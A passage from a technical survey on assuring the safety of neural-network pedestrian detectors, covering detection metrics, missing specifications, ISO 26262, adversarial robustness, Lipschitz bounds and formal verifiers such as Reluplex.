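4. The program multiplies each box's confidence by the class probabilities of its cell and discards boxes with low results.
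5. Several of the remaining boxes often surround the same object. A procedure called non-maximum suppression keeps the box with the highest score, deletes others of the same class that overlap it too much, and repeats this with the next highest.

Engineers measure the overlap between two boxes as intersection over union, or IoU:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area that both boxes cover}}{\text{area that at least one box covers}}$$

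Intersection over union (IoU) is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not overlap. If two boxes are each 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and one is shifted 10 pixels to the right of the other, they share 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, so their IoU is 0.6.

Steps 4 and 5 are ordinary code, which assessors can check in the usual way, but it can still cause harm. *A Study on Real-time Object Detection using Deep Learning* (2026) describes non-maximum suppression as a way to remove duplicate or overlapping boxes. Two boxes with an IoU of 0.6 may be duplicates, or they may surround two people walking side by side. With an IoU limit of 0.5, the procedure deletes one box in either case.

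### Scoring a detector

To score a detector, engineers compare its boxes with boxes people drew around the objects in test images. They commonly count a predicted box as correct if it has the right class and an IoU of at least 0.5 with a drawn box that no other prediction has already matched. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of drawn boxes that the detector found.

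Both depend on how much confidence a box needs before it counts. A lower threshold finds more pedestrians but usually also produces more false alarms. Average precision summarises the whole range of thresholds. In its simplest form, engineers sort the boxes from most to least confident, note the precision so far each time they reach a correct one, add up these values and divide by the number *N* of real objects:

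$$\text{AP} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k\ \text{correct}} P(k)$$

Here *P*(*k*) is the precision among the *k* most confident boxes, and the sum covers only the positions *k* where the box is correct. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of this figure over all classes. Some benchmarks also average over several IoU thresholds.

None of these figures reflects which objects the detector missed. Suppose four pedestrians stand in front of a car and two detectors each output four boxes, including one false alarm.

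| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian at 10 m | Found, confidence 0.95 | Missed |
| Pedestrian at 30 m | Found, 0.90 | Found, 0.95 |
| Pedestrian at 60 m | Found, 0.60 | Found, 0.90 |
| Pedestrian at 90 m | Missed | Found, 0.60 |
| False alarm | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Precision and recall | 0.75 and 0.75 | 0.75 and 0.75 |
| Average precision | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Both detectors have an average precision of (1 + 1 + 0.75)/4. At 30 kilometres per hour, a car needs about 5 metres to stop on a dry road once the brakes are fully on. With detector A, the car can stop for the nearest pedestrian, while with detector B it doesn't brake for that person.

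Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning*, gave the opposite example, in which a car travelling at 30 kilometres per hour fails to detect a pedestrian 500 metres away. The miss hardly matters for emergency braking, but it lowers the score as much as missing someone directly in front of the car. They concluded that the usual metrics make a network look less safe than it is, though Detector B shows that they can also make one look safer.

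Willers and colleagues also pointed out that the timing of errors matters. Suppose a detector processes 20 images per second and misses a pedestrian in 10 images out of 100. Its recall is 90 per cent whether the misses are scattered or consecutive. If they are scattered, software that tracks objects from one image to the next can fill the gaps. If they are consecutive, the detector loses the pedestrian for half a second, in which the car travels about 4 metres.

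### Labelled data in place of a requirement

All these scores treat the labels in the test data as the correct answers. In conventional software, a written requirement would determine what is correct. In *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016) called the lack of a formal specification in the usual sense the main difficulty with image classification. Ideally, a classifier should give the same answer as a person.

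The function *f*(*x*) gives the class that a person would assign to image *x*. A trained network computes an approximation of it, *f̂*(*x*). Nobody has a formula for *f*. Engineers know its value only for images that somebody has labelled, so the intended function is specified by a set of example points, as *Safe AI* (2022) explains. An engineer can check whether the network agrees with *f* on those images, but not on others.

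Huang and colleagues therefore checked a narrower property. They took one image *x* and a small region η around it in which a person would certainly see the same thing, and called the network's decision safe if

$$\hat f(y) = \hat f(x) \quad \text{for every } y \text{ in } \eta$$

This test requires no definition of a car or a pedestrian, and deep networks often fail even this. But passing it does not show that the original answer was right, because a network that classified every image as a bird would pass on every image.

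In 2020, Cheng, Huang and colleagues distinguished the problem of a missing specification from that of network size in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*. They studied a network from Audi that reads a camera image and suggests where the car should go next. One sensible requirement is that it must never suggest steering strongly left when the road bends strongly right. The part about steering is a simple inequality on the output, but nobody can write the part about the road as a condition on pixel values, and a faster computer or a smaller network would not help.

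Cheng and colleagues worked around this by training a second network to recognise right-hand bends from values in the later layers of the first. They could then reason about all inputs for which the second network detected a bend. But the second network was also trained on labelled examples, and if it misses some real bends, the proof doesn't cover them and the guarantee becomes statistical. For some conditions, such as traffic in the neighbouring lanes, it did little better than chance.

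The instructions for the people who label the images are often the closest thing to a written requirement. They must specify whether a person on an electric scooter counts as a pedestrian, and how to label a mannequin, a reflection in a shop window or someone mostly hidden behind a van. An assessor can read and criticise these instructions, but they are written for people who already know what a pedestrian looks like.

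### What ISO 26262 took for granted

*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) examines what happens when developers apply the road-vehicle safety standard to a trained component. The standard follows the V model, in which engineers refine requirements step by step down to code, then test each level. This assumes a complete specification of each component. A training set used in place of a specification is necessarily incomplete, so nobody can be sure that the component always avoids hazards.

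Developers can still write a high-level requirement to identify pedestrians and trace it to the hazard of hitting them. They can also specify what data to collect and check whether the collected data match. But they cannot trace the requirement to the network's weights. Salay and colleagues, following earlier work by Spanfelner and others, suggested that perception may be "inherently unspecifiable", because people rely partly on examples to recognise categories such as pedestrians.

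They recommended conventional programming wherever engineers can specify a function completely. For perception, they proposed accepting partial specifications. For example, a rule that pedestrians are less than 9 feet tall could filter out some false detections, but it would not help when the network misses a pedestrian. They also thought better training data alone was unlikely to make the error rate low enough for the higher integrity levels, and recommended fault tolerance, such as using several different recognisers and treating disagreement between them as a sign of a possible error.

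Training can produce different weights each time, even with the same data, and the resulting networks may behave alike while differing greatly inside, so it is hard to reuse parts of an earlier safety assessment. Salay and colleagues also advised against "end-to-end" systems, in which one network turns sensor data directly into steering commands, because assessors can no longer examine lane detection and path planning as separate components with stable functions.

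The software part of the standard specified 75 development techniques, of which 34 applied to individual units of software. About 40 per cent of those 34 had no meaning for a trained component. One of them forbids using the same variable name for several purposes, a rule that helps people read code but has no counterpart in a set of weights. Other techniques still worked, since engineers can inject faults into a network by breaking connections or changing weights at random, and they can test boundary values on any component without looking inside it. Salay and colleagues proposed that the standard state the purpose of each technique, so that developers could find an equivalent for trained components. A follow-up report, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), went through the software part requirement by requirement and suggested adaptations.

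The discussion was about deep networks, but the analysis covered trained models in general, so the 40 per cent figure would be much the same for a network with one hidden layer.

### Nine safety concerns, and the longer lists that followed

Willers and colleagues at Bosch, a large supplier of car components, listed nine technical reasons why a deep network for perception might be unsafe or hard to assess. They cited Kurd and Kelly's criteria as similar earlier work, but considered those criteria purely functional and wanted to describe the underlying causes.

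The last column of the table shows whether the same concern would affect the Dalal and Triggs detector, which has no hidden layers. These entries are inferences from the detector's design, and Willers and colleagues did not make the comparison.

| Concern | Example for a pedestrian detector | Does the 2005 detector share it? |
|---|---|---|
| The data do not represent the real world well | Few images from rainy nights | Yes |
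| The world changes after training | New kinds of vehicle appear | Yes |
| The network's behaviour is incomprehensible | Nobody can explain a missed pedestrian | Much less, as its features have known meanings |
| Behaviour in rare critical situations is unknown | A person lying on the road | Yes |
| Confidence information is unreliable | High confidence in a wrong answer | Yes, as its raw score is not a probability |
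| The network is brittle | Noise or a sticker changes the result | To some extent |
| Test data are too similar to training data | Neighbouring video images in both sets | Yes |
| Results depend on the quality of the labels | Labellers overlooked some pedestrians | Yes |
| The metrics neglect safety | Near and distant people count equally | Yes |

Seven of the nine concerns apply fully to a detector without hidden layers. They arise from learning by example in an open world, or from how people test the result. Willers and colleagues remarked that many of the concerns may hold for other kinds of machine learning. They also matched each concern with possible remedies, such as labelling guidelines and rules for separating the data, but left open when a concern has been reduced enough. Many remedies yield a number, and often no analysis can determine what value is safe.

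In *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023), Abrecht, Hirsch and other members of the same group later expanded the list to fourteen concerns in four categories: the open world, the data, the network's own characteristics, and analysis and evaluation. They regarded the concerns about the open world and evaluation as relevant to any component of an automated vehicle, and those about data and network characteristics as specific to deep learning. Some of the data concerns are probably not specific to deep learning, since wrong labels and leaks between training and test data would also harm a linear classifier. Only four of the fourteen concerns are about network characteristics: side effects of choices made while building the model, poor estimates of uncertainty, brittleness and incomprehensibility.

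Other lists divide the problem differently. *AI Hazard Management* (2023) compiled a preliminary list of hazards from the literature on AI in general. In *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024), Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues turned such a list into a procedure for building a safety case and tried it on a driverless regional train. Developers break a broad concern, such as lack of robustness, into specific conditions, such as fog or heavy rain, and write pass-or-fail requirements for each. The researchers warned that fixed thresholds for a single component can create false confidence, because the effect on the whole system may be unclear.

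Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, noted that there is still no generally accepted list of limitations and chose an existing set of five. Two of these, efficiency and plausibility, are missing from the nine concerns of 2020. Efficiency matters because a network that needs too much computing time may detect a pedestrian too late. Plausibility matters because a network may report, with high confidence, a pedestrian floating in mid-air.

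### The 2003 criteria applied to a detector

Kurd and Kelly intended their four criteria for most types of neural network, so it is reasonable to apply them to a detector they did not have in mind.

The criterion of correct mapping becomes much harder to meet, because it compares the network's function with a target function, and for pedestrians the target exists only as labels on a limited number of images. Kurd and Kelly allowed the network to be restricted to part of its target, but this helps less for a detector than for a controller, where the part might be a range of engine speeds. If a detector were restricted to "adults in daylight", people would again have to judge where that category ends. The analysis of units and weights would also have to cover millions of weights.

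Repeatability during learning becomes easier to achieve, because developers usually freeze a detector before they install it. Willers and colleagues described a way to keep improving such a detector, in which vehicles send useful new images to a data centre, engineers train and validate a new version, and the manufacturer installs it by radio link or in a workshop. The old problem returns with each update, because the new version may miss a pedestrian whom the previous one found. But engineers can look for such losses before release, using all their test data and computers, whereas SCANN had to limit learning during operation.

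Faulty image inputs are hard to define because nobody can specify the set of valid images. A range check can reject a clearly faulty engine temperature of 5,000 degrees, but it accepts every camera image because each pixel may take any value between 0 and 255. Engineers can detect a completely black image or a broken cable, but it is less clear whether mud on part of the lens makes an input faulty. An image of a person in a dinosaur costume is certainly not faulty, though few training sets contain one.

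Hazardous outputs are just as hard to define, because an output that is safe for one image may be fatal for another. An empty list of boxes is correct for an empty road but disastrous if a child is standing on it. A monitor that checks only the output can't distinguish the two cases. It can still reject implausible detections, such as a pedestrian who is four metres tall or who disappears within a few milliseconds, but the vehicle needs other information, such as radar, to find someone the detector missed.

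### Separating depth, size and task

To tell the effects of depth, size and task apart, it helps to change one thing and hold the others as constant as possible.

The 2005 detector had 3,780 weights and no hidden layers, yet nobody could specify its target function, define its faulty inputs or state which of its outputs were hazardous. Those difficulties therefore come from its task, finding pedestrians in images.

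If the small network with 4 inputs had six hidden layers of 10 units instead of one such layer, it would have 611 parameters instead of 61, but it would still have a specification. Its inputs could still be four engine measurements with known ranges, and engineers could still compare its output with a look-up table on a grid of points, though perhaps a finer one.

A shallow network can also be very large. A network with a single hidden layer of 50 units would need about 30 million parameters to process the 602,112 numbers in the original YOLO's input image. Nobody could review that many weights individually or understand how the network works, and random tests would cover the possible images no better than they do for a deep network. Engineers don't use such a network partly because it would probably perform poorly.

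Object detection is hard to assure both because the network has many inputs and because the objects it must detect have no precise definition. A small network could be given only the height, width, speed and distance of an object that radar has already located, and decide whether it is a pedestrian. Engineers could test it within minutes on a fine grid covering all permissible inputs. They would then know how it answers across the whole input range, but would still have no specification for judging which answers were right.

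Depth itself makes a network harder to explain. In a network with one hidden layer, every hidden unit works directly on the inputs, so an engineer can display a unit's weights as a picture of what it responds to. A unit in the twentieth layer combines the outputs of the nineteenth, which have no agreed meanings, so explaining it means explaining the earlier layers first. Abrecht and colleagues attributed the incomprehensibility of neural networks partly to learned features that replace well-understood ones, and partly to the large number of units and their nonlinear functions. Stacking layers contributes to the first cause, while the second depends largely on the network's size. Depth also affects timing, because a computer can calculate the units of one layer in parallel but has to finish each layer before starting the next.

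Schnitzer and colleagues likewise wrote that large numbers of learned parameters and the complexity of a system's surroundings create a gap between what people intend the system to do and what they manage to specify. They did not name the number of layers as a separate reason. Depth contributes indirectly, because deep networks worked so well on images that manufacturers wanted to use them in vehicles.

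### A change of degree or of kind

Deep detectors arguably only made existing difficulties larger. Developers in the 1990s also trained networks from examples, and the result was already a black box. The sleep monitor Questar had unreliable error bars and no check for unfamiliar data, problems that closely match concerns Willers and colleagues listed more than twenty years later. If so, the methods for small networks are a sound starting point, and engineers mainly need to scale them up.

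The argument for a change in kind is that some of the older methods need information that a camera task cannot provide at any scale. An engineer who is unsure what an engine controller should do at a certain speed and load can find out by experimenting on the engine. But no instrument can measure whether a shape behind a parked van is a pedestrian, so a person has to judge, and two people may disagree. More computing power also cannot supply the known input ranges that a grid of tests needs, or the list of dangerous outputs that an output monitor needs.

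The second argument is the stronger one for the task, but it does not show that a break occurred in 2012 or that depth caused one. Questar was a small network, and nobody could write down its target. It had to reproduce the judgement of clinicians, because no instrument could settle for certain whether a patient was asleep. Its role protected the patient, because a clinician read the result and made the diagnosis. An emergency braking system has to act within about a second, which is too little time for a driver who is not watching the road to correct it.

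## What stacking layers does to sensitivity, 2013 to 2021

A year after AlexNet won the ImageNet competition, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that they could change the network's answer by altering an image too slightly for a person to notice. They did this for every image they tried, on AlexNet and every other network in the study, and called the altered images adversarial examples. In one set of pictures, AlexNet classified every altered image as an ostrich.

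In some networks, a small error in the input grows at every step as each layer passes its output to the next. Most of the later evidence does not support this as a general rule.

### Chosen changes and random noise

Let *x* be an image whose pixel values run from 0 to 1, and *l* a wrong class. Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest change *r* that makes the network answer *l*:

$$\text{minimise } \|r\| \quad \text{so that} \quad f(x+r) = l \ \text{ and every pixel of } x+r \text{ stays between 0 and 1}$$

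Here ‖*r*‖ is the length of *r*, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Finding the exact minimum is hard, so they approximated it with an optimisation program. For 64 images given to AlexNet, the average distortion was about 0.0065, or fewer than two steps on the usual 0-to-255 brightness scale.

Random changes of the same size cause almost no errors. Szegedy and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 100 units on MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. Deliberately chosen changes averaging 0.058 made it misclassify every training image. Random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors, and noise of size 0.3, which is clearly visible, caused an error rate of 5 per cent. An engineer who tests a network by adding random noise to images will therefore almost never find an adversarial example.

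Other networks also misclassified the same altered images. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images in half and trained a network of the same design on each half. They made adversarial examples for the first network and enlarged the changes to size 0.1. The second network misclassified 43 per cent of these, compared with 2.7 per cent of images with random noise of that size. This weakens Salay and colleagues' proposal to treat disagreement between recognisers as a warning, because recognisers that make the same mistake would not trigger it.

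### Multiplying the layers' constants

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input. The slope bound *K* in the grid tests for small networks was a number at least as large as this constant. For two layers with constants *L*₁ and *L*₂, and any two inputs *x* and *y*,

$$\|f_2(f_1(x)) - f_2(f_1(y))\| \;\le\; L_2\,\|f_1(x) - f_1(y)\| \;\le\; L_2 L_1\,\|x-y\|$$

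The first layer multiplies the difference by at most *L*₁, and the second multiplies the result by at most *L*₂. The constant of a network with any number of layers is therefore at most the product of the layers' constants. ReLU never increases the distance between two values, so the constant of a ReLU layer is at most the largest factor by which its weights can stretch a difference, which a computer can calculate quickly.

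Szegedy and colleagues calculated such bounds for the eight layers of AlexNet that have weights. They range from 2.75 to 11 and multiply to about 793,000, excluding the layers that normalise contrast. Suppose the winning class leads the runner-up by 10 points. A change of length *d* can move each score by at most 793,000 × *d*, so it can shrink the lead by at most twice that. Changes shorter than about 0.0000063 therefore cannot alter the answer. The smallest possible change to a digital image, one brightness step in one colour value of one pixel, has a length of 0.0039, about 600 times as much, so the guarantee is correct but covers no real change. Szegedy and colleagues stressed that a small enough bound would rule out adversarial examples, but a large one does not prove that they exist.

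The product of the layers' constants is usually far above the network's true constant, partly because different layers stretch most in different directions. Suppose a first layer multiplies one input by 10 and another by 0.1, and a second layer multiplies the first value by 0.1 and the second by 10. Each layer has a constant of 10, so the product is 100. But the two layers together leave both inputs unchanged, so the true constant is 1.

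The product bound can also be too high because it ignores units switching off. A network can compute the absolute value of *x* as ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*). Only one of the two units is on at a time, so the slope never exceeds 1 in size, but the product bound is 2 because it is calculated as if both units were on. *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018) proves that no other choice of weights for this function brings the product bound below 2.

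Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, analysed how these errors accumulate. In an idealised case, where each layer stretches strongly in only one direction and these directions are random, each set of ReLUs between two layers makes the product too large by a factor of about π. For five layers the factor is π⁴, or nearly 100. They also trained networks with 20 units per hidden layer and only two inputs, which let them estimate the true constant quite accurately by searching a grid of points.

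| Layers, counting the output layer | Product bound | Improved bound by Scaman and Virmaux | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33 | 21 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 134 | 73 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |

Between 4 and 10 layers, the product bound grew more than 580-fold, while the measured constant grew 2.6-fold. The network with seven layers was no more sensitive than the one with four. These are small networks trained on one artificial data set, but they show that a bound can grow much faster with depth than the network's actual sensitivity.

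The number of grid points to test grows with the slope bound raised to the power of the number of inputs. For the ten-layer network with two inputs, a bound 1,126 times too large means about 1.3 million times as many tests as necessary.

A grid search is infeasible for AlexNet. For a copy of the network with different weights, Scaman and Virmaux obtained a product of 36 million and an improved bound of about 5 million, but did not establish how far these are above the true constant. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) notes that a network's slopes near a particular input may be much smaller than its global constant, and that a bound for that neighbourhood is enough to rule out adversarial examples there. Later verification programs use this by computing guaranteed output ranges for one small region at a time.

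### Ten layers that fold a line into 1,024 pieces

Some deep networks really are extremely sensitive. Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, gave an example that takes a single number *x* between 0 and 1. Each layer computes

$$g(x) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(x - \tfrac12\big)$$

Below 1/2, only the first ReLU is on and the slope is 2. Above 1/2, both are on and the slope is 2 − 4 = −2. The graph is a tent that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0.

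A second layer applies *g* to the output of the first. As *x* goes from 0 to 1/2, *g*(*x*) covers the whole range from 0 to 1, so the graph of *g*(*g*(*x*)) forms a complete tent over that half and its mirror image over the other. This graph has four straight pieces with slopes of 4 or −4. Each additional layer doubles both the number of pieces and their steepness, so *k* layers give 2^*k* pieces with slopes of size 2^*k*.

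Ten layers, with 20 ReLUs in total, produce 1,024 linear pieces. This network has 61 parameters, as many as the small network with 4 inputs and 10 hidden units. In a network with one hidden layer, each ReLU can add only one bend to the graph, so the same function needs at least 1,023 units and 3,070 parameters.

Suppose the correct input is 0, which gives an output of 0, but a sensor reports 0.001. The ten layers then produce 0.002, 0.004, 0.008, 0.016, 0.032, 0.064, 0.128, 0.256, 0.512 and 0.976. An input error of 0.001 has moved the output across almost its whole range.

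Despite this sensitivity, an engineer can test the network thoroughly. With a single input and a slope of 1,024, a grid of 51,200 points limits the error between points to 0.01. Testing them all takes about 0.05 seconds at a million tests per second. An engineer who knew only the product of the layers' constants would have to assume a slope of 102,400,000, 100,000 times too high, and the tests would take 85 minutes. With more inputs, the same overestimate would make the tests impossible.

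A shallow network can be as sensitive as the deep one in this example. The network with one hidden layer and 1,023 units computes the same function, so it magnifies errors just as much. Even a single ReLU has a slope of 1,024 if its weight is 1,024. Depth lets a network reach that slope with few units and no weight larger than 4 in absolute value. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) shows that depth loses its advantage in this example if one measures networks by a norm, which reflects the size of the weights, instead of by the number of units.

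Stacking can also make a network less sensitive. If each tent is only 0.4 high, its slopes have size 0.8. Ten such layers produce a single tent about 0.054 high and shrink an input error to about a tenth of its size. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* proves that the oscillation disappears whenever each tent is at most half as high as Telgarsky's.

### How many pieces trained networks have

Telgarsky chose his weights by hand, and training might never produce anything like them. *Depth-Width Trade-offs for ReLU Networks via Sharkovsky's Theorem* (2019) noted that his proof does not cover even a slightly modified tent. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019), Hanin and Rolnick added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and biases of a network like Telgarsky's, and the number of pieces fell sharply.

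A ReLU network divides its input space into pieces and computes a weighted sum on each one. Along a straight line through that space, a layer of 20 ReLUs can cut each piece into at most 21, so three such layers could produce up to 9,261 pieces. Hanin and Rolnick proved that with random starting weights, the average number of pieces along a line grows only in proportion to the number of units. Their experiments found about one piece per unit, so a network with three layers of 20 would have about 60 pieces along a line.

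They then trained networks on MNIST and counted the pieces along lines from the origin through training images. The number fell slightly early in training and rose again later, but stayed near the number of units throughout, while the networks reached accuracies of 95 to 98 per cent. In a second paper, *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019), the two researchers extended the result to whole regions of input space. With *N* units and *n* inputs, the average number of activation patterns (lists of which units are on and which are off) is at most about

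$$\frac{N^{n}}{n!}$$

when there are more units than inputs, whatever the depth. This is also the approximate number for one hidden layer. The number stayed far below the theoretical maximum even when they trained networks to memorise random data, a task for which more pieces would have been useful.

This makes Bianchini and Scarselli's result less worrying for assurance, because ordinary training did not produce their exponentially intricate networks in these experiments. However, the experiments used small networks without convolution, and the theorem on activation patterns excludes networks that reuse the same weights in several places, as detectors do. Enough patterns also remain to matter when engineers use them as test targets.

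However, having few pieces does not make a network robust. A linear classifier has only one piece for each class score, and it still has adversarial examples.

### Fragile networks with one hidden layer or none

Szegedy and colleagues included a linear classifier with no hidden layers among their MNIST models. Deliberate changes to the images, averaging 0.062 in size, were enough to make it misclassify every training image. For the two networks with two hidden layers, the averages were 0.058 and 0.065. Stronger limits on the linear classifier's weights raised its average to 0.14, but also raised its error on ordinary test images from 7.4 to 20 per cent.

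The number of inputs helps to explain this. Suppose a linear classifier has *n* inputs and each weight has size 1/√*n*. If an attacker changes every input by ε in the direction that hurts most, the effects add up to

$$n \times \varepsilon \times \frac{1}{\sqrt n} = \varepsilon\sqrt n$$

If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel and the total is typically about ε. With no hidden layer, the chosen change is 28 times as effective as the random one for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, and about 1,100 times as effective for a colour image of 640 by 640 pixels.

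Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) proved a similar result in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, for networks with one hidden layer and random weights. (They count the output layer as the second.) Each input consists of *d* numbers of typical size 1, so its length is √*d*. With high probability, the network's output and its slope in the steepest direction are both about 1 in size, whatever *d* is. The slope also hardly changes over short distances, so the network behaves almost like a linear function there. A single step of length about 1 in the steepest direction therefore changes the sign of the output. That step is about 1/√*d* of the input's length, which is less than a tenth of one per cent when *d* is 1.2 million.

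The theorem requires that the hidden layer is not exponentially large and, for ReLU, that it has somewhat more units than the network has input dimensions. In experiments with one hidden layer, the single step changed the answer for every sampled input once the network had more than about 50 input dimensions and 50 hidden units. Bubeck and colleagues also tried networks with up to six hidden layers. The step worked on these too, but deeper networks apparently needed more input dimensions and hidden units before it succeeded every time.

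These results show that neither depth nor a fault in training is necessary for adversarial examples, but they don't show how fragile a trained network is, because the weights are random. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) covers a wider range of nonlinear functions. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) removes the restrictions on width and extends the proofs to convolutional networks.

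Measuring sensitivity exactly is hard even for shallow networks. Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing the Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network with one hidden layer is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in time polynomial in the network's size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that, under a standard assumption, the worst-case time must grow steeply with the number of inputs.

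A second hidden layer does matter here. According to the same paper, for networks with two hidden layers it is NP-hard even to guarantee an estimate within any fixed factor of the true Lipschitz constant. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) earlier proved that no fast method can guarantee a tight estimate. These theorems all concern the worst case, so the constant may be much easier to estimate for a particular network, especially one with few inputs.

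### Varying depth and width separately

The best theoretical support for the claim that depth increases sensitivity holds only under several conditions. In *Robustness in deep learning*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022) studied how much a small random change in the input changes the output on average. They found that the effect of depth depends on the size of the random initial weights.

A ReLU layer with random weights loses about half of the signal's energy, because it turns negative values into zero. A common method called He initialisation uses larger starting weights to compensate. For *L* layers of width *m*, with *d* inputs and *o* outputs, Zhu and colleagues proved that the average sensitivity is then at most about

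$$\sqrt{\frac{L^3 m}{d}}\;e^{-m/L^3} + \sqrt{\frac{o}{d}}$$

For an MNIST network with 784 inputs, 10 outputs and a width of 1,000, this bound rises from 0.11 with two layers to about 13 with ten, ignoring constant factors. With a width of 16,384, it is 0.11 at both depths. Depth therefore raises the bound much more in a narrow network than in a very wide one.

The older LeCun initialisation does not compensate for the lost energy. It multiplies the bound by about 0.71 for each layer beyond the second, so the bound for a ten-layer network is about 1/16 of that for a two-layer network. The extra layers help by weakening the whole signal, including the differences between classes that the network needs. Zhu and colleagues acknowledged that deep networks with this initialisation are difficult to train.

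They tested these predictions on MNIST with 2 to 10 layers and widths from 16 to 16,384. Sensitivity rose with depth under He initialisation and fell under LeCun initialisation, as predicted. The theory for deep networks assumes "lazy" training, in which the weights barely move from their starting values. It also averages over random input changes, and the MNIST results of Szegedy and colleagues show that a network's response to random changes may be a poor guide to its response to deliberately chosen ones. Adding layers at a fixed width also adds parameters, so the experiments do not hold network size constant.

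Experiments with actual attacks give mixed results. Most use adversarial training, which generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the network to classify them correctly. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) reports on networks with 343 combinations of depth and 512 of width, adversarially trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. For the same amount of computation, deep and narrow networks were more robust than shallow and wide ones. This comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of depth, and it is evidence against the idea that depth causes fragility.

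Robustness also depends on where the layers are. *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2021) found that making the last of a network's three stages shallower or narrower could improve robustness, while doing the same to the earlier stages harmed it. *RobArch* (2023) started from a standard network with 3, 4, 6 and 3 blocks of layers in its four stages. The most robust arrangement had 5, 8, 13 and 1, making it deeper overall but with a very short last stage. Networks with five or six stages were much less robust, but each added stage also reduces the image's resolution, so depth was not the only change.

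*Concave Certificates* (2026) varied depth from 2 to 6 at a fixed width and trained on 1,000 MNIST images. Under adversarial training, the gap between training and test accuracy did not grow sharply with depth. In contrast, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) suggests that, among neural networks of five depths that detect intrusions in computer networks, the deeper ones were easier to attack. Their inputs are measurements of network traffic, so the result may not carry over to images.

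These experiments used classifiers, which give one answer per input. An attacker can make a detector miss an object, misplace its box, give it the wrong class or report an object that isn't there. For emergency braking, missing a pedestrian is usually the worst of these errors. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers* (2024) and *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) therefore deal with detectors directly. The figures for AlexNet and MNIST do not show how robust a 2026 detector such as YOLO26 is.

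Measured robustness also depends on the attack. Bubeck and colleagues recount that adversarial training first produced networks that withstood single-step attacks but not multi-step ones. Engineers then trained networks against the stronger attacks, which improved robustness. An assessor given a robustness figure for a detector therefore needs to know which attack produced it, how much the attack changed the inputs, and which version of the detector the engineers tested.

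## Proving properties of networks, 2010 to 2026

When an attack fails to fool a network, a stronger attack may still succeed. A proof that covers every input in a stated set rules this out for that set. Verifiers are programs that search for such proofs. In 2010 they could handle networks with one hidden layer of up to 20 units. By 2026 they could settle many questions about networks with millions of parameters, though for image networks usually only over very small sets of inputs.

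### The form of a property

A verifier needs a condition on the inputs and a condition on the outputs, both written as linear inequalities. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, provides a good example. Its networks read five numbers: the distance ρ to another aircraft (the intruder), the angle θ at which the intruder lies, its heading ψ relative to the drone's own, and the speeds of the two aircraft. They give a score to each of five advisories, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side. The advisory with the lowest score wins. One property concerns an intruder that is straight ahead and approaching:

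$$1500 \le \rho \le 1800,\quad -0.06 \le \theta \le 0.06,\quad \psi \ge 3.10,\quad v_{\text{own}} \ge 980,\quad v_{\text{int}} \ge 960$$

Distances are in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second. For every input in this range, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score.

The verifier searches for a violation, which is an input in the range for which the "clear of conflict" score is less than or equal to each of the other four scores. This condition adds four more linear inequalities. Finding such an input gives the engineers a failing test case, while establishing that none exists proves the property.

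Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella published an early verifier in 2010, for networks whose units have S-shaped response curves. It replaced each curve with straight pieces and passed the problem to a general-purpose solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold at once. If the solver found a violation that did not occur in the real network, the verifier fitted the pieces more closely to the curve and tried again. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that this method could handle only networks with at most 20 hidden units.

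### How Reluplex searches

Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues built at Stanford University, verifies ReLU networks. Fixing which ReLUs are active reduces the network to a weighted sum, and linear programming can then quickly decide whether any input satisfies all the inequalities. The obvious method is therefore to try every activation pattern, but a network with 300 ReLUs has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ of them.

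Reluplex avoids most of this work by postponing the decision. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming, and gives every ReLU two variables, one for its input and one for its output. During the search, the two variables may temporarily hold values that don't satisfy the ReLU function.

Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that computes ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*). They ask whether an *x* between 0 and 1 can produce an output between 0.5 and 1.

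1. All variables start at 0. The output is too low, so the program raises it to 0.5.
2. The output must equal the sum of the two ReLUs, so the program raises the outgoing value of ReLU(*x*) to 0.5.
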